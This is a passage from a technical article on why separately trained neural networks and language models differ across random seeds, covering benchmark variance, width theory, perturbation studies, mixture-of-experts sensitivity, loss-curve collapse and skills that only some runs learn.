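With HellaSwag's standard deviation of 0.12 points (0.0012 as a fraction), f could be about 6%, or some 580 coin-flip questions. Any two models would differ on about half of these, roughly 290, with one right and the other wrong. These differences mostly cancel, so the two totals would typically be only about 17 questions apart.

Madaan and colleagues also report a HellaSwag standard deviation of 0.21 points, averaged over all 21 checkpoints. This allows about 18% of the questions, or 1,780, to be coin flips. That is three times the 6% at the end of training because the share depends on the square of the standard deviation. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. A measured value of 0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.22, so the share of coin flips at the end of training could be as low as 3% or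 as high as 19%.

The calculation also changes which tests look unstable. HumanEval's standard deviation is twice that of ARC-C, but HumanEval has so few questions that this corresponds to coin flips on about 20% of them, compared with 35% for ARC-C.

Real questions can fall anywhere between a certainty and a coin flip. A question that nine runs in ten get right adds about a third as much to the variance as a coin flip does. If a run answers a question correctly with probability p, the question contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total number correct, and two runs differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p). If the questions are independent, the expected share on which two runs differ is therefore 2 × N × (standard deviation of accuracy)² for any mixture of easy and hard questions, where N is the number of questions.

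PIQA questions have only two options, so two models that are both right or both wrong on a question must have given the same answer. The formula implies that two of the ten models would agree on about 94% of the questions. Agreement among the small PolyPythias runs was only moderate, with a kappa near 0.5, which would mean about 75% agreement on a two-option test. Perhaps larger models agree much more often, or perhaps the questions are not independent.

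If independence fails, runs could disagree without their scores showing it. On a test that is half history and half geography, for example, some runs might learn more history and others correspondingly more geography. Every run could then get the same total while giving very different answers. The standard deviation would be zero, and the formula would wrongly imply perfect agreement. Only comparing the models' individual answers can rule this out.

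### Whether the variance is harmless

The machine-learning researcher Keller Jordan also relied on independence when he argued that such variance is largely harmless. He trained image classifiers many times and found that their errors were close to independent, so a network that was unlucky on one image was hardly more likely than usual to be wrong on another.

If that is so, the run with the best test score was just lucky with the particular images in the test. It would have no advantage over the others on a new set of images from the same source, and with enough images all the runs would score the same. A developer would gain nothing by discarding the "worse" runs, and one who could afford only a single run would lose little.

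Jordan also argued that some disagreement between runs is unavoidable. Suppose the runs are well calibrated as a group, so that about 70% of the images that 70% of them label "cat" really show cats. The runs must then disagree about those images, so their test scores will vary.

The HellaSwag results fit this explanation well. Madaan and colleagues also scored their models on 100 HellaSwag questions, selected and weighted to represent the whole test. If questions are independent, a test a hundred times shorter should have about ten times the spread, which would raise the average standard deviation from 0.21 to 2.1 points. The team measured 2.06. If some runs had been better than others at everything, shortening the test would have increased the spread much less. The comparison is only approximate because the 100 questions were not a random sample.

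Other tests fit less well. If questions are independent, the spread between seeds can't exceed the ordinary standard error, which depends only on the score and the number of questions. The team reports that seed variance is generally well below its 95% confidence intervals, but those intervals extend 1.96 standard errors to each side, so dividing by 1.96 gives a fairer comparison. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the spread between seeds is 0.87 points and the standard error is about 0.55. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the spread is 0.23 and the standard error is 0.14.

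On these tests, some runs must therefore have done better or worse on many questions. The cause could be superficial. In both tests, the model writes out its reasoning and a program then extracts the final answer, so a run that often words its answers unusually would lose marks throughout. The difference would still appear on a new set of similar questions.

Coin flips are an even less plausible explanation for the grammar results at three billion parameters. Each of the two unstable BLiMP subtests contains thousands of sentence pairs, so independent flips would produce a standard deviation below one point. The runs differed by 7 points on one subtest and 8 on the other. BLiMP builds its sentences from templates, so a model that slightly favors the wrong pattern can get hundreds of similar pairs wrong together.

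Jordan's argument is also narrower than the word "harmless" suggests, because it covers only new inputs that resemble the training data. Hu and colleagues tested other inputs on a 360-million-parameter model trained with three seeds on C4, a collection of web text. C4's creators had removed every page containing a curly bracket, which excluded most computer code and many formulas. Across the three seeds, the gap between the highest and lowest final loss was 0.0015 nats per token on held-out C4 text, 0.007 to 0.008 on other general web text, and 0.059 to 0.106 on code, mathematics and scientific papers.

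The seeds therefore differed 40 to 70 times more on material that the training data had largely excluded. The gap was also large in practical terms. The best and worst seeds were 0.106 nats apart on code, about two-thirds of the 0.155 nats by which training on nearly four times as much text lowered the average loss.

These figures come from three seeds of a small model, so they don't show whether the gap narrows with scale, but they suggest that near-perfect agreement on familiar text is poor evidence of agreement elsewhere. Even on familiar text, the differences are "harmless" only on average over many questions. One run can still answer a particular question correctly while another gets it wrong.

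### What the ten runs leave untested

The ten models all read their data in the same order, so they can't show the effect of a different order at seven billion parameters. The billion-parameter results suggest that changing the order would make little difference to ordinary scores, but they are weaker evidence about rare events, such as a loss spike that a particular sequence of batches might trigger.

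Ten runs are also too few to measure how often training fails. The tiny spread on HellaSwag shows that none of these runs went badly wrong, but even if a quarter of all runs failed, ten runs would all succeed about 6% of the time. A sample of ten from the fifty smaller runs could easily have included neither of the two outliers.

Comparing the models' individual answers would require no new training. The team already had each model's results on every question, because it used them to calculate the confidence intervals, but it published only totals and averages. With the full results, anyone could check the independence assumption and see whether the seven-billion-parameter models agree more often than the small ones.

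All ten runs stopped after pretraining. A small difference between two pretrained models could shrink or grow during later stages of training, and the pretrained models' benchmark scores can't show which.

Finally, the models had not yet learned some of the skills that the benchmarks test. Madaan and colleagues noticed that the spread between seeds stayed fairly constant as scores improved, so they suggest that their estimates may hold for longer training. That is reasonable for skills that improve gradually, but when the team trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the same data mixture, its score on standard MMLU stayed low until about 800 billion tokens and then jumped. The ten smaller runs had stopped at about a quarter of that many tokens.

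With only one larger run, nobody knows whether a second would have jumped at the same point. If half of a group of runs had risen from 26% to 46% while the other half still scored at chance, the standard deviation would be 10 points, about twenty times that of the ten models.

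## Why wider networks vary less and longer training can undo it

The Pythia runs suggested that larger models agree more closely across seeds, and theory offers a reason based on width, the number of units in each layer. In an image network, width is the number of channels per layer. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, it is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, report that the variance in a network's output due to initialization is inversely proportional to width.

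### Averaging over more units

To define this variance, imagine training many networks on the same data in the same order, each from different starting weights. For any input, their outputs scatter around an average:

initialization variance = average of (one network's output − average output of all the networks)²

Wider networks vary less between runs for the same reason that larger samples make opinion polls more precise. In the theory, the final layer averages contributions from N units, and the units of a very wide layer behave like independent draws from one distribution. The average of N independent draws has 1/N of the variance of a single draw. In an infinitely wide network, the effects of random starting weights would average out completely, and every initialization would lead to the same outputs.

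Suppose a network of width 256 gives the correct next word a score that varies among initializations with a standard deviation of 0.4. Widening the network sixteenfold, to 4,096, divides the variance by 16 and the standard deviation by √16 = 4, so the score would vary by only 0.1 if nothing else changed. But at a fixed depth, the widening also multiplies the number of parameters by about 256, because most weights connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next.

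Real language models become alike more slowly than this. The KL divergence between two similar models is roughly proportional to the squared difference between their outputs, so it should shrink like a variance, falling to a sixteenth with 256 times the parameters. The trends that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured imply a fall only to between a third and a half. Some of the gap arises because larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, but even if depth grew in proportion to width, the divergence should fall to about a sixth. Data order may also contribute, since it changed with the seed in the Pythia runs, whereas Vyas and colleagues held it fixed.

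The result also depends on how the training settings change with width. Vyas and colleagues used μP (maximal update parameterization), which adjusts the starting weights and the learning rate so that units learn at the same pace in narrow and wide networks. With standard settings, the consistency disappeared, and the widest transformers failed to learn because their learning rate was too high.

A narrower spread can partly reflect a lower loss. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports five runs at each size of BERT, an older type of language model, on molecules written as text. From the Tiny size to the Base size, the 95% confidence interval for the average validation loss narrowed from ±0.0053 to ±0.0011. But the loss also fell from 0.470 to 0.136, so the interval narrowed only from ±1.1% to ±0.8% of the loss.

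### Longer training needs wider networks

The width a network needs to behave like an infinitely wide one depends on the task. Vyas and colleagues found that a width of 128 was enough for one pass through five million small, simple images. Four passes through ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, required a width of about 512. Four-layer transformers needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass through a collection of Wikipedia articles.

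On the harder tasks, including language modelling, networks of different widths followed the same loss curve at first, but the narrower ones later fell behind. Wider networks stayed on the shared curve for longer, so the width needed to stay on it grows with the length of training.

These growing gaps are between networks of different widths rather than between seeds, and chance explains only a small part of them. Vyas and colleagues tested this by averaging the outputs of several narrow networks, which removes most of the variance from initialization. The average still did worse than one wide network because narrow networks share a systematic shortfall, which the team calls bias. This bias was much larger than the variance.

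The inverse-width rule may not hold late in training. The theory treats a finite network as a slightly corrected version of an infinite one, and it predicts that the gap in loss between the two should also shrink in inverse proportion to width. After long training, the gap shrank at rates that differed from task to task and were far from the predicted rate. When networks made many passes over the same 200,000 images during training, the variance on those images did not approach zero even at the largest widths.

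Vyas and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed training time. Frontier developers increase width and training length together, and the experiment doesn't show which has the larger effect on run-to-run variation.

### One changed weight

Training can also magnify small differences. To study this, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and paused at a chosen point. They copied the network, added a little noise to the copy's weights, and trained both networks to the end on identical batches, with all other randomness switched off. Any difference between the finished networks therefore had to come from the added noise.

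To see whether the two networks had reached the same solution, the team calculated the loss barrier between them. It blended their weights, taking a fraction α from network A and the rest from network B, and measured how much worse the blend was than its ingredients:

barrier = largest value, over all α from 0 to 1, of loss(αA + (1 − α)B) − [α × loss(A) + (1 − α) × loss(B)]

If A and B both have a loss of 0.1 and the worst blend has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.4. A and B then lie in separate valleys, with a ridge of high-loss networks between them. If the barrier is zero, they share a valley.

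Changing a single weight at the start of training sent the two networks into separate valleys. A barrier could also arise between networks that do the same thing with their units in a different order, so the team rearranged the units of one network to match the other as closely as it could, but this didn't lower the barrier. The networks had probably learned different functions, although a better matching method might bring them closer.

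The sensitivity faded quickly. Noise added 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers, and by the halfway point only noise about a tenth as large as the starting weights had any effect. Longer training therefore makes a network less sensitive to new noise, but it also gives early differences more time to grow.

Kwok and colleagues then looked for settings that would make the early phase less sensitive. The most stable network they tried had eight wide layers and about as many parameters as the original. It was shallower as well as wider, so width may not fully explain its stability. Lengthening the warm-up, the opening period in which the learning rate rises to its peak, from 2% to 20% of training also helped. Combining the two changes reduced the barrier further, but a disturbance at the very start of training still separated the networks.

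Adam, an optimizer from the family that most language-model developers use, made the classifier less stable. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Adam reduced a different effect, that of the overall scale of the starting weights, which the study varied over a 25-fold range in similar classifiers. With a simple optimizer and a low learning rate, test accuracy differed by 26.5 points across these scales, and extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 barely changed that. Adam cut the difference to 4.3 points. These figures use averages over ten seeds at each scale, so they don't measure differences between seeds. Adam can make the starting scale nearly irrelevant and still leave two seeds in separate valleys.

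### The same test on language models

In small language models, the effect of changing one weight depends heavily on the architecture. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the KL divergence from the original model at the end of training was only 13% of what a new seed produced, and the loss barrier was zero. In a mixture-of-experts model, the divergence was 81% of what a new seed produced, and there was a clear loss barrier, though much lower than between two seeds.

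A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Sometimes the router gives two experts almost equal scores, and a tiny rounding difference determines which one receives the token. Only that expert then learns from the token, so the weights begin to differ between runs and further routing choices change. Xin found that nearly all the routing choices that changed in the first 16 steps were such near-ties.

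This matters at larger scale because most of the leading open models now use mixtures of experts. Xin saw no sign that larger mixture-of-experts models are less sensitive to rounding. When splitting the work differently among processes changed the rounding, models with 25, 68 and 117 million parameters ended up 81%, 88% and 86% as different as a new seed would have made them. The dense model's stability may not hold under other conditions. With coarser 16-bit arithmetic, its figure for the same kind of change rose to 58%. All these models also trained on only 20 million tokens, far fewer than usual for their size. The Pythia models are dense too, but they trained for much longer, and a change in rounding affected them about as much as a new data order.

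Timing mattered here, as it did for the image classifiers. When Xin changed the rounding 10% of the way through a mixture-of-experts run, the final model changed about 35% as much as it would have with a new seed. When the rounding changed 84% of the way through, the effect was 2% of a new seed's.

Sensitivity may not decline steadily, however. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) disturbed a 77-million-parameter language model at ten points during a run of 5,000 steps. Changing the weights by about one part in 100,000 at step 2,000 altered the model's top prediction for 35.7% of tokens 200 steps later but barely affected the loss. On a sample of 200 PIQA questions, 28 answers changed but accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. The same disturbance at step 4,000 changed none of the 200 answers.

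Liu and colleagues developed a score to identify the sensitive moments, but the learning rate predicted them better. Across the ten points, the distance between the two copies' updates after 200 steps had a correlation of 0.98 with the learning rate and 0.64 with the score. The model may have been more sensitive at step 2,000 largely because the learning rate was still higher, which made its updates larger.

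The team also disturbed only the optimizer's running averages, and this had about as much effect as disturbing the weights. That helps explain why the mislabelled Pythia runs diverged even though they began with only slightly different optimizer states.

In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a similar disturbance changed only 2.3% of top predictions. The model's size could account for the greater stability, but so could the experiment's different data and settings, or its starting point, a published model that had already finished pretraining.

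Longer pretraining doesn't always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, again disturbing one of two copies. On two of the five tasks, the barriers were largest for the model with the most pretraining. Fine-tuning a billion-parameter model on school maths problems gave a similar result, but image classifiers became more stable with more pretraining. The team suspects that the BERT models had fitted their pretraining data too closely, since they had gone through it about 100 times. If so, the result may not carry over to models that see most of their text only a few times.

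### Why sources of chance don't add up

If initialization and data order contributed independently to the final loss, their variances would add. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested this with a 300-million-parameter language model and a training set of 200 million tokens. They trained it five times with only the initialization varying, five times with only the data order varying, and five times with both. The standard deviations of the final loss were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082. Independent contributions would have given a larger spread when both varied:

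√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105

With only five runs, the true standard deviation behind the measured 0.0082 could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.024, so simple addition remains possible.

Image classifiers provide much stronger evidence. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), Jordan trained 4,000 networks for each combination of three sources of chance: initialization, data order and random alterations to the images. After one pass through the data, varying a single source produced 25% to 40% less variation in test accuracy than varying all three. After 64 passes, varying any one source produced as much variation as varying all three. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen had already found that different sources had similar effects and that changing one bit of the starting weights was enough to produce a very different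 network. They attributed this to the instability of training itself.

Once a small difference has sent two runs to separate solutions, another difference adds little further variation. In the same way, reshuffling a thoroughly shuffled pack of cards doesn't make the order any more random.

A short run doesn't fully mix the effects of different sources of randomness, so those effects can still be distinct. In Xin's briefly trained mixture-of-experts models, a new data order changed the final predictions about one and a half times as much as a new initialization did.

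A developer therefore can't expect to halve the variance by fixing one of the two seeds. The inverse-width result covers only initialization, so even if extreme width removed all the variance from starting weights, a new data order might still produce nearly the full spread. The Pythia models became more alike with size even though their seeds changed both initialization and data order, so size probably dampens the effect of data order too, but the inverse-width result doesn't quantify that reduction.

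### Loss curves with a common shape

Vyas and colleagues left open what happens when width and training length grow together. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found a remarkably regular pattern, at least in the loss. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict either chess moves or images broken into tokens. The models had three layers and widths from 768 to 2,048, and the researchers trained each size on roughly the amount of data that made the best use of its computation.

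Larger models train for longer and reach a lower loss, so the team rescaled each curve before comparing them. It measured progress as a fraction x of the full run and subtracted L₀, the estimated loss that no model could avoid:

rescaled loss at x = (loss at x − L₀) / (final loss − L₀)

Every rescaled curve ends at 1, whatever the model's size. The curves also nearly coincided before that point, which Qiu and colleagues call scaling collapse.

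They judged the match by comparing two quantities at each point in training. The collapse deviation is the standard deviation of the rescaled loss across all sizes and seeds, divided by its average. The noise floor is the standard deviation of the avoidable loss (the loss minus L₀) across seeds of one size, divided by its average. With a constant learning rate, the two were about equal. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the collapse deviation dropped below the noise floor for up to the last half of the run. By this measure, rescaled curves from different sizes matched more closely than the ordinary curves of two seeds of the same size.

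The comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because only the collapse deviation uses rescaled curves. Suppose an unlucky seed has an avoidable loss 2% above average both near the end of training and at the end. The noise floor includes the full 2%, but rescaling divides the curve by its own final value, so the 2% cancels. Qiu and colleagues point out that dividing by the average final loss instead would bring the deviation back up to the noise floor. The result does establish that size has very little effect on the shape of the curve.

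A common approximation for the loss suggests why. If t is the number of training tokens, p is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants, then in suitable units

loss = L₀ + t^(−a) + p^(−b)

When computation is used optimally, the final values of the last two terms stay in a fixed ratio, r = b/a. The rescaled loss is then (r × x^(−a) + 1) / (r + 1), which no longer contains p. If training data grows too quickly with model size, the ratio changes and the curves separate. Qiu and colleagues saw this in the chess models when they increased the data in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 1.2 instead of 1.02.

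The pattern extends to larger models. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found it in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, and *Abra* (2026) reports it for image generators. For the pattern to appear, the language models had to share the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter and the same optimizer memory, which is the fraction of training over which the optimizer averages its updates. The Llama 2 models didn't meet these conditions, and their curves did not collapse.

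These results are good evidence that small runs can predict the loss curve of a larger one when the developer scales the settings consistently. Small runs can also help expose faults in a larger one. In a 1.8-billion-parameter run, Bergsma and colleagues could see a numerical problem as a departure from the common curve well before the ordinary loss curve began to rise.

A loss curve can't show which solution a run has reached, because it reduces the model to one number at each point in training. Xin's original mixture-of-experts model and eight others that differed from it only in rounding finished with losses between 4.58 and 4.61, within the range of runs with new seeds. But the eight models' top predictions matched the original's on only 69% of tokens. A large run could therefore follow the predicted loss curve exactly and still produce any one of many models with similar losses but different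 predictions.

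## Skills that some runs learn and others do not

A run can fail to learn a skill without any visible effect on its loss. Suppose the skill matters for one token in 100,000 and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.00003 nats, far less than the 0.0007 nats that separated three seeds of a three-billion-parameter model.

Some skills are close to all-or-nothing because a run either finds a general method for the task or doesn't. Results across seeds are then bimodal, falling into two separate clusters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such splits explain many "emergent" capabilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size.

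### From failure to success in addition

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add whole numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. They made the task easier by writing the numbers from last digit to first and adding markers to show which digits belonged together. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. They varied either the width of a six-layer network or the number of layers in a network of width 512, and trained each size with 200 different seeds.

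On 40-digit problems, the smallest models failed whatever their seed. At intermediate sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one with accuracy near zero and one with high accuracy. The split was sharpest at widths of 256 and 512 in one series, and at two and four layers in the other. Larger models mostly succeeded, but a few runs failed even at the largest sizes.

The second cluster appeared abruptly, at model sizes well below those where most runs succeeded. Beyond that point, increasing the size mainly changed the share of runs in each cluster. The team suggests that the split begins when a model first has enough capacity for the general method. In a second task, which required counting from one number to another, one-layer models of every width were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on but failed at twice that length. With two layers, about three-quarters of the 250 seeds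 succeeded.

### One run at each size

Researchers usually train one model at each size, which can be misleading when some runs learn a skill and others do not. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. The average over many seeds rises steadily, but a researcher with one run per size would see a single jump from failure to success 71% of the time. The size at which the jump appeared would depend partly on luck. It would be the second size in 15% of cases, the third in 34% and the fourth in 23%. In another 25% of cases, a larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded.

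Single runs can also produce a smooth rise. Among the addition models that succeeded, accuracy improved with size, so a series that happened to succeed early would climb gradually. Zhao and colleagues found both patterns among their seeds. One of their measures, breakthroughness, divides the total gain by a typical step between neighbouring sizes:

breakthroughness = total gain / √(median of the squared steps)

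BIG-bench's "breakthroughness" measure is higher when a skill appears suddenly as models get larger. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 90 and 95 give a value of about 27, while scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 95 give 3.8. Two researchers who used the same design but different seeds could therefore disagree about whether the ability had emerged suddenly.

Larger models aren't always more likely to succeed. When the team widened its four-layer counting models, average accuracy first fell and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, so the dip came from fewer runs succeeding.

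The settings may be partly responsible, because all the counting models used the same learning rate, which is unlikely to suit every width equally well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with randomly chosen settings and found that 7.9% of those settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Some of the failures in very small models could therefore be due to poor tuning, and better settings might shift the range of sizes in which some runs learn the skill and others do not.

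### Whether the scoring creates the clusters

The strict scoring could have produced these clusters by itself. A model that gets each digit right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 40 digits right only 1.5% of the time. At 99% per digit, it will get all 40 right 67% of the time, and at 99.9%, 96% of the time. Runs with small, continuous differences in per-digit accuracy could therefore look as if they had split into failures and successes.

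To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues replaced the score with a continuous one, which has no cut-off for a run to narrowly miss or pass. For each problem, they took the lowest probability the model gave any token of the correct answer, then averaged these values over all problems. They chose the lowest because even failing models get most tokens right, so averaging over tokens would hide the errors. The addition runs still formed two clusters on the new measure. In the counting task, the lower cluster was more spread out.

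### Multiple-choice questions in a pretrained model

To avoid pretraining a language model dozens of times, the team took Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the last layer's weights with random ones. It then trained the models on text mixtures containing different shares of MMLU exam questions, using 80 seeds per mixture for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one.

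The split was clearest in the 0.5-billion-parameter model when MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, with runs forming separate clusters in both accuracy and the loss on the answers. The team checked the loss with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from the closest single-peaked distribution. A departure this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. When MMLU made up 5%, accuracy was low and hid the clusters, but the loss showed them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also split, and the loss again showed clusters that accuracy had hidden, so a pass-or-fail score can evidently hide a split as well as create one.

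The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so training had not simply broken down in the low-scoring runs.

The experiment is still a weak substitute for repeated pretraining. Every run inherited the same lower layers, which held most of what Qwen2.5 had learned, and this should make the runs more alike than independent ones. But a finished network with a random last layer is an unusual starting point, and some runs may have failed only because they had not recovered from the reset. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. The clusters may also have differed in how well they handled the multiple-choice format rather than in their knowledge of the subjects. All ten of the seven-billion-parameter Llama-style runs had failed to master that format.

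### Variance that rises and then falls

The spread between runs follows from the share that succeed. Let q be the probability that a run learns the skill and D the number of points that learning it adds to a score, and suppose that runs within a cluster score the same. The average lies qD above the lower cluster. Successful runs are (1 − q)D above the average and failed runs are qD below it, so

variance = q × [(1 − q)D]² + (1 − q) × (qD)² = D² × q(1 − q)

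standard deviation = D × √(q(1 − q))

If success is worth 60 points, the standard deviation is about 13 points when q is 0.05, 30 when it is 0.5, and 13 again when it is 0.95. As models grow and q rises from near 0 to near 1, the variance in this one skill increases and then shrinks.

The standard deviation falls slowly as the success rate nears 100%. It is still 6 points when 99% of runs succeed, and it drops to 1 point only when about one run in 3,600 fails.

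Small models can agree with one another because none of them has learned a skill. In Allen-Zhu's experiments at 1.3 billion parameters, every model could only guess on a simple two-step test. The models were given the birth years of three people, told that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the second group's birth years. Reruns at that size would show almost no variance in this skill. A developer who extended the trend would expect none in larger models, even though some of those runs might start to succeed.

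If a benchmark score varies little between runs, a skill that only some runs learn can strongly affect only a small share of the questions. If half the runs learn a skill that adds 60 points on some fraction of the questions, the skill alone gives the total score a standard deviation of 30 points times that fraction. At seven billion parameters, HellaSwag scores have a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so such a skill could affect only about 40 of the test's 10,042 questions.

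Making models larger can also split runs by which rule they learn, rather than by whether they learn a skill. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should move the main auxiliary verb, "does", to the front. A simpler, wrong rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The question examples in the training data fitted both rules. With three layers, 80 runs clustered around 70% on sentences where the two rules produce different questions. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied one rule consistently, but which rule they applied depended on the seed. Some runs learned the wrong rule even when all the other training sentences favoured the right one.

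In similar experiments, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found that some runs never settled on either rule. Their accuracy on the separating sentences kept swinging during training, although their training loss was as steady as the other runs'. Their final result therefore depends partly on when training stops.

### Why larger models succeed more often

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied a puzzle in which a few of many switches control a light. Flipping any one of those few turns the light on or off, and the other switches do nothing. The position of a single switch doesn't reveal whether the light is on, so a network has to find the right combination of switches. If three of 100 switches work, it has 161,700 possible combinations to choose from.

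The team trained 50 networks for each combination of width and dataset size and counted how many succeeded. Wider networks needed less data to succeed. Each unit starts with random connections, and a few happen to start in a good position to find the working switches. A wider network has more units, so it is more likely to include one of these.

In the simplest version of this idea, one lucky unit is enough. If each of r units is lucky with probability π, the network succeeds with probability

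q = 1 − (1 − π)^r

If one unit in a thousand is lucky, q is 5% with about 50 units, 50% with about 700 and 95% with about 3,000. The number of units therefore has to grow nearly sixtyfold for q to rise from 5% to 95%. Real networks learn in more complicated ways, but the calculation shows how luck could affect whether a run learns the skill over a wide range of network sizes.

### The same pattern in full pretraining runs

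The fifty Pythia runs allow a test without resetting any layers. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave all of them short prompts that each called for one skill. In one prompt, a sequence appeared twice, and the model had to supply the missing last item of the second copy. Some runs at the smallest sizes never learned to do this, but all ten runs at each of the 160 million and 410 million parameter sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Identifying who receives something in a sentence with two names was harder, and most runs still lacked that skill at around 124 million parameters.

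These results depend on single prompts. When the team tried several copying prompts on the 410-million-parameter models, only seven of the ten runs answered all of them correctly. The other three included just one of the two runs with loss spikes, so instability in training doesn't explain all the failures.

Baherwani and colleagues also examined what changed in the successful runs. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. At the same time, several attention heads (the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use) began to focus on the relevant tokens. When the team copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier one recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that the lack of these patterns had been limiting performance. It also suggests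 that larger models may succeed more often because they have more heads in which a useful pattern can form. Adding heads did improve learning in the team's artificial tasks.

The jump came at different times in different runs, so the probability of success at the end of training is the share of runs in which the skill has appeared by then. Longer training can raise that share, as can a larger model. Random timing causes a lasting difference between runs only if some of them end before the skill appears.

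A skill can also appear abruptly without depending much on chance. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tracked a type of attention head that continues repeated sequences, using three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and text length. The standard deviation of the time these heads took to appear was about 2% to 16% of the average. Repeated sequences are common in text, so every run trains on many of them. The Pythia runs that Fehlauer and colleagues compared also agreed more closely on common words than on rare ones. Chance probably matters most for skills that are rarely needed during training.

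### How contingency could move to new skills

Larger models may settle the skills that divided small ones and then divide over rarer skills. A theory of why loss falls smoothly with size gives a way to estimate how many. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each either learned or not, and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. The k-th skill on the list helps with a share of the text proportional to

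k^(−(α + 1))

where α is a constant. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger learns ten times as many skills. The avoidable loss comes from the skills it has not learned, and after n skills it is proportional to n^(−α). Many small jumps then add up to a smooth curve.

In this theory, the network learns the first n skills on the list and none after that. If instead chance decided whether it learned each skill between, say, n/3 and 3n, the number of these undecided skills would be proportional to n. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083. A network ten times larger would then have ten times as many undecided skills, each about twelve times rarer, so the share of text they affect would fall by only 17%. Disagreement between Pythia runs fell by 27% for each tenfold increase in size, which is not far from that figure.

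The variation in total loss between seeds would shrink much faster. If chance decides each skill independently, most of the gains and losses cancel, and this variation, as a share of the avoidable loss, falls by a factor of √10 (about 3.2) for each tenfold increase in size. On these assumptions, larger runs would have increasingly similar losses but differ in a growing number of rare skills.

Real language models fit the theory only partly. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens on which the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The losses of different tokens also did not form two clusters. These results suggest that most predictions draw on several skills at once. But the comparison covered many tokens in one model per size, so the losses of many seeds on a single task could still form two clusters.

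When a score depends on many skills, the effect of chance depends on how the skills combine. If 25 independent skills contribute equally to a 60-point gain, and each has an even chance of being learned, the standard deviation across runs is 6 points, compared with 30 if the whole gain depended on one skill. But if a task requires all of ten skills, and each run learns each skill independently with a probability of 95%, only about 60% of runs can do the task.

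### How many skills are near a threshold

The addition experiment shows that some runs can learn a skill that others do not, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. Researchers already knew that performance on inputs longer than those in training varies greatly with the seed, so Allen-Zhu avoided such tests when comparing designs. The Pythia tests used ordinary pretraining but covered only a few elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

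Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they reach the same loss, which would leave little room for some runs to learn a skill that others do not. Earlier work had found this pattern across different model sizes, settings and designs. Taken literally, the assumption conflicts with the question-formation models, which learned opposite rules despite consistent training losses. It may still hold for broad benchmarks, where many skills average out, and fail for narrow ones.

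*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) comes closest to counting such skills. It classifies 46 tasks by how performance changed as models improved. Performance rose smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). The other 28 included tasks with sudden jumps, reversals, noisy results or no trend. Seed-dependent skills could produce several of these patterns, but so could differences in the data or the wording of a test, and the classification doesn't separate these causes. In one comparison, scores on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one group of models but improved steadily in another group that used a different setup.

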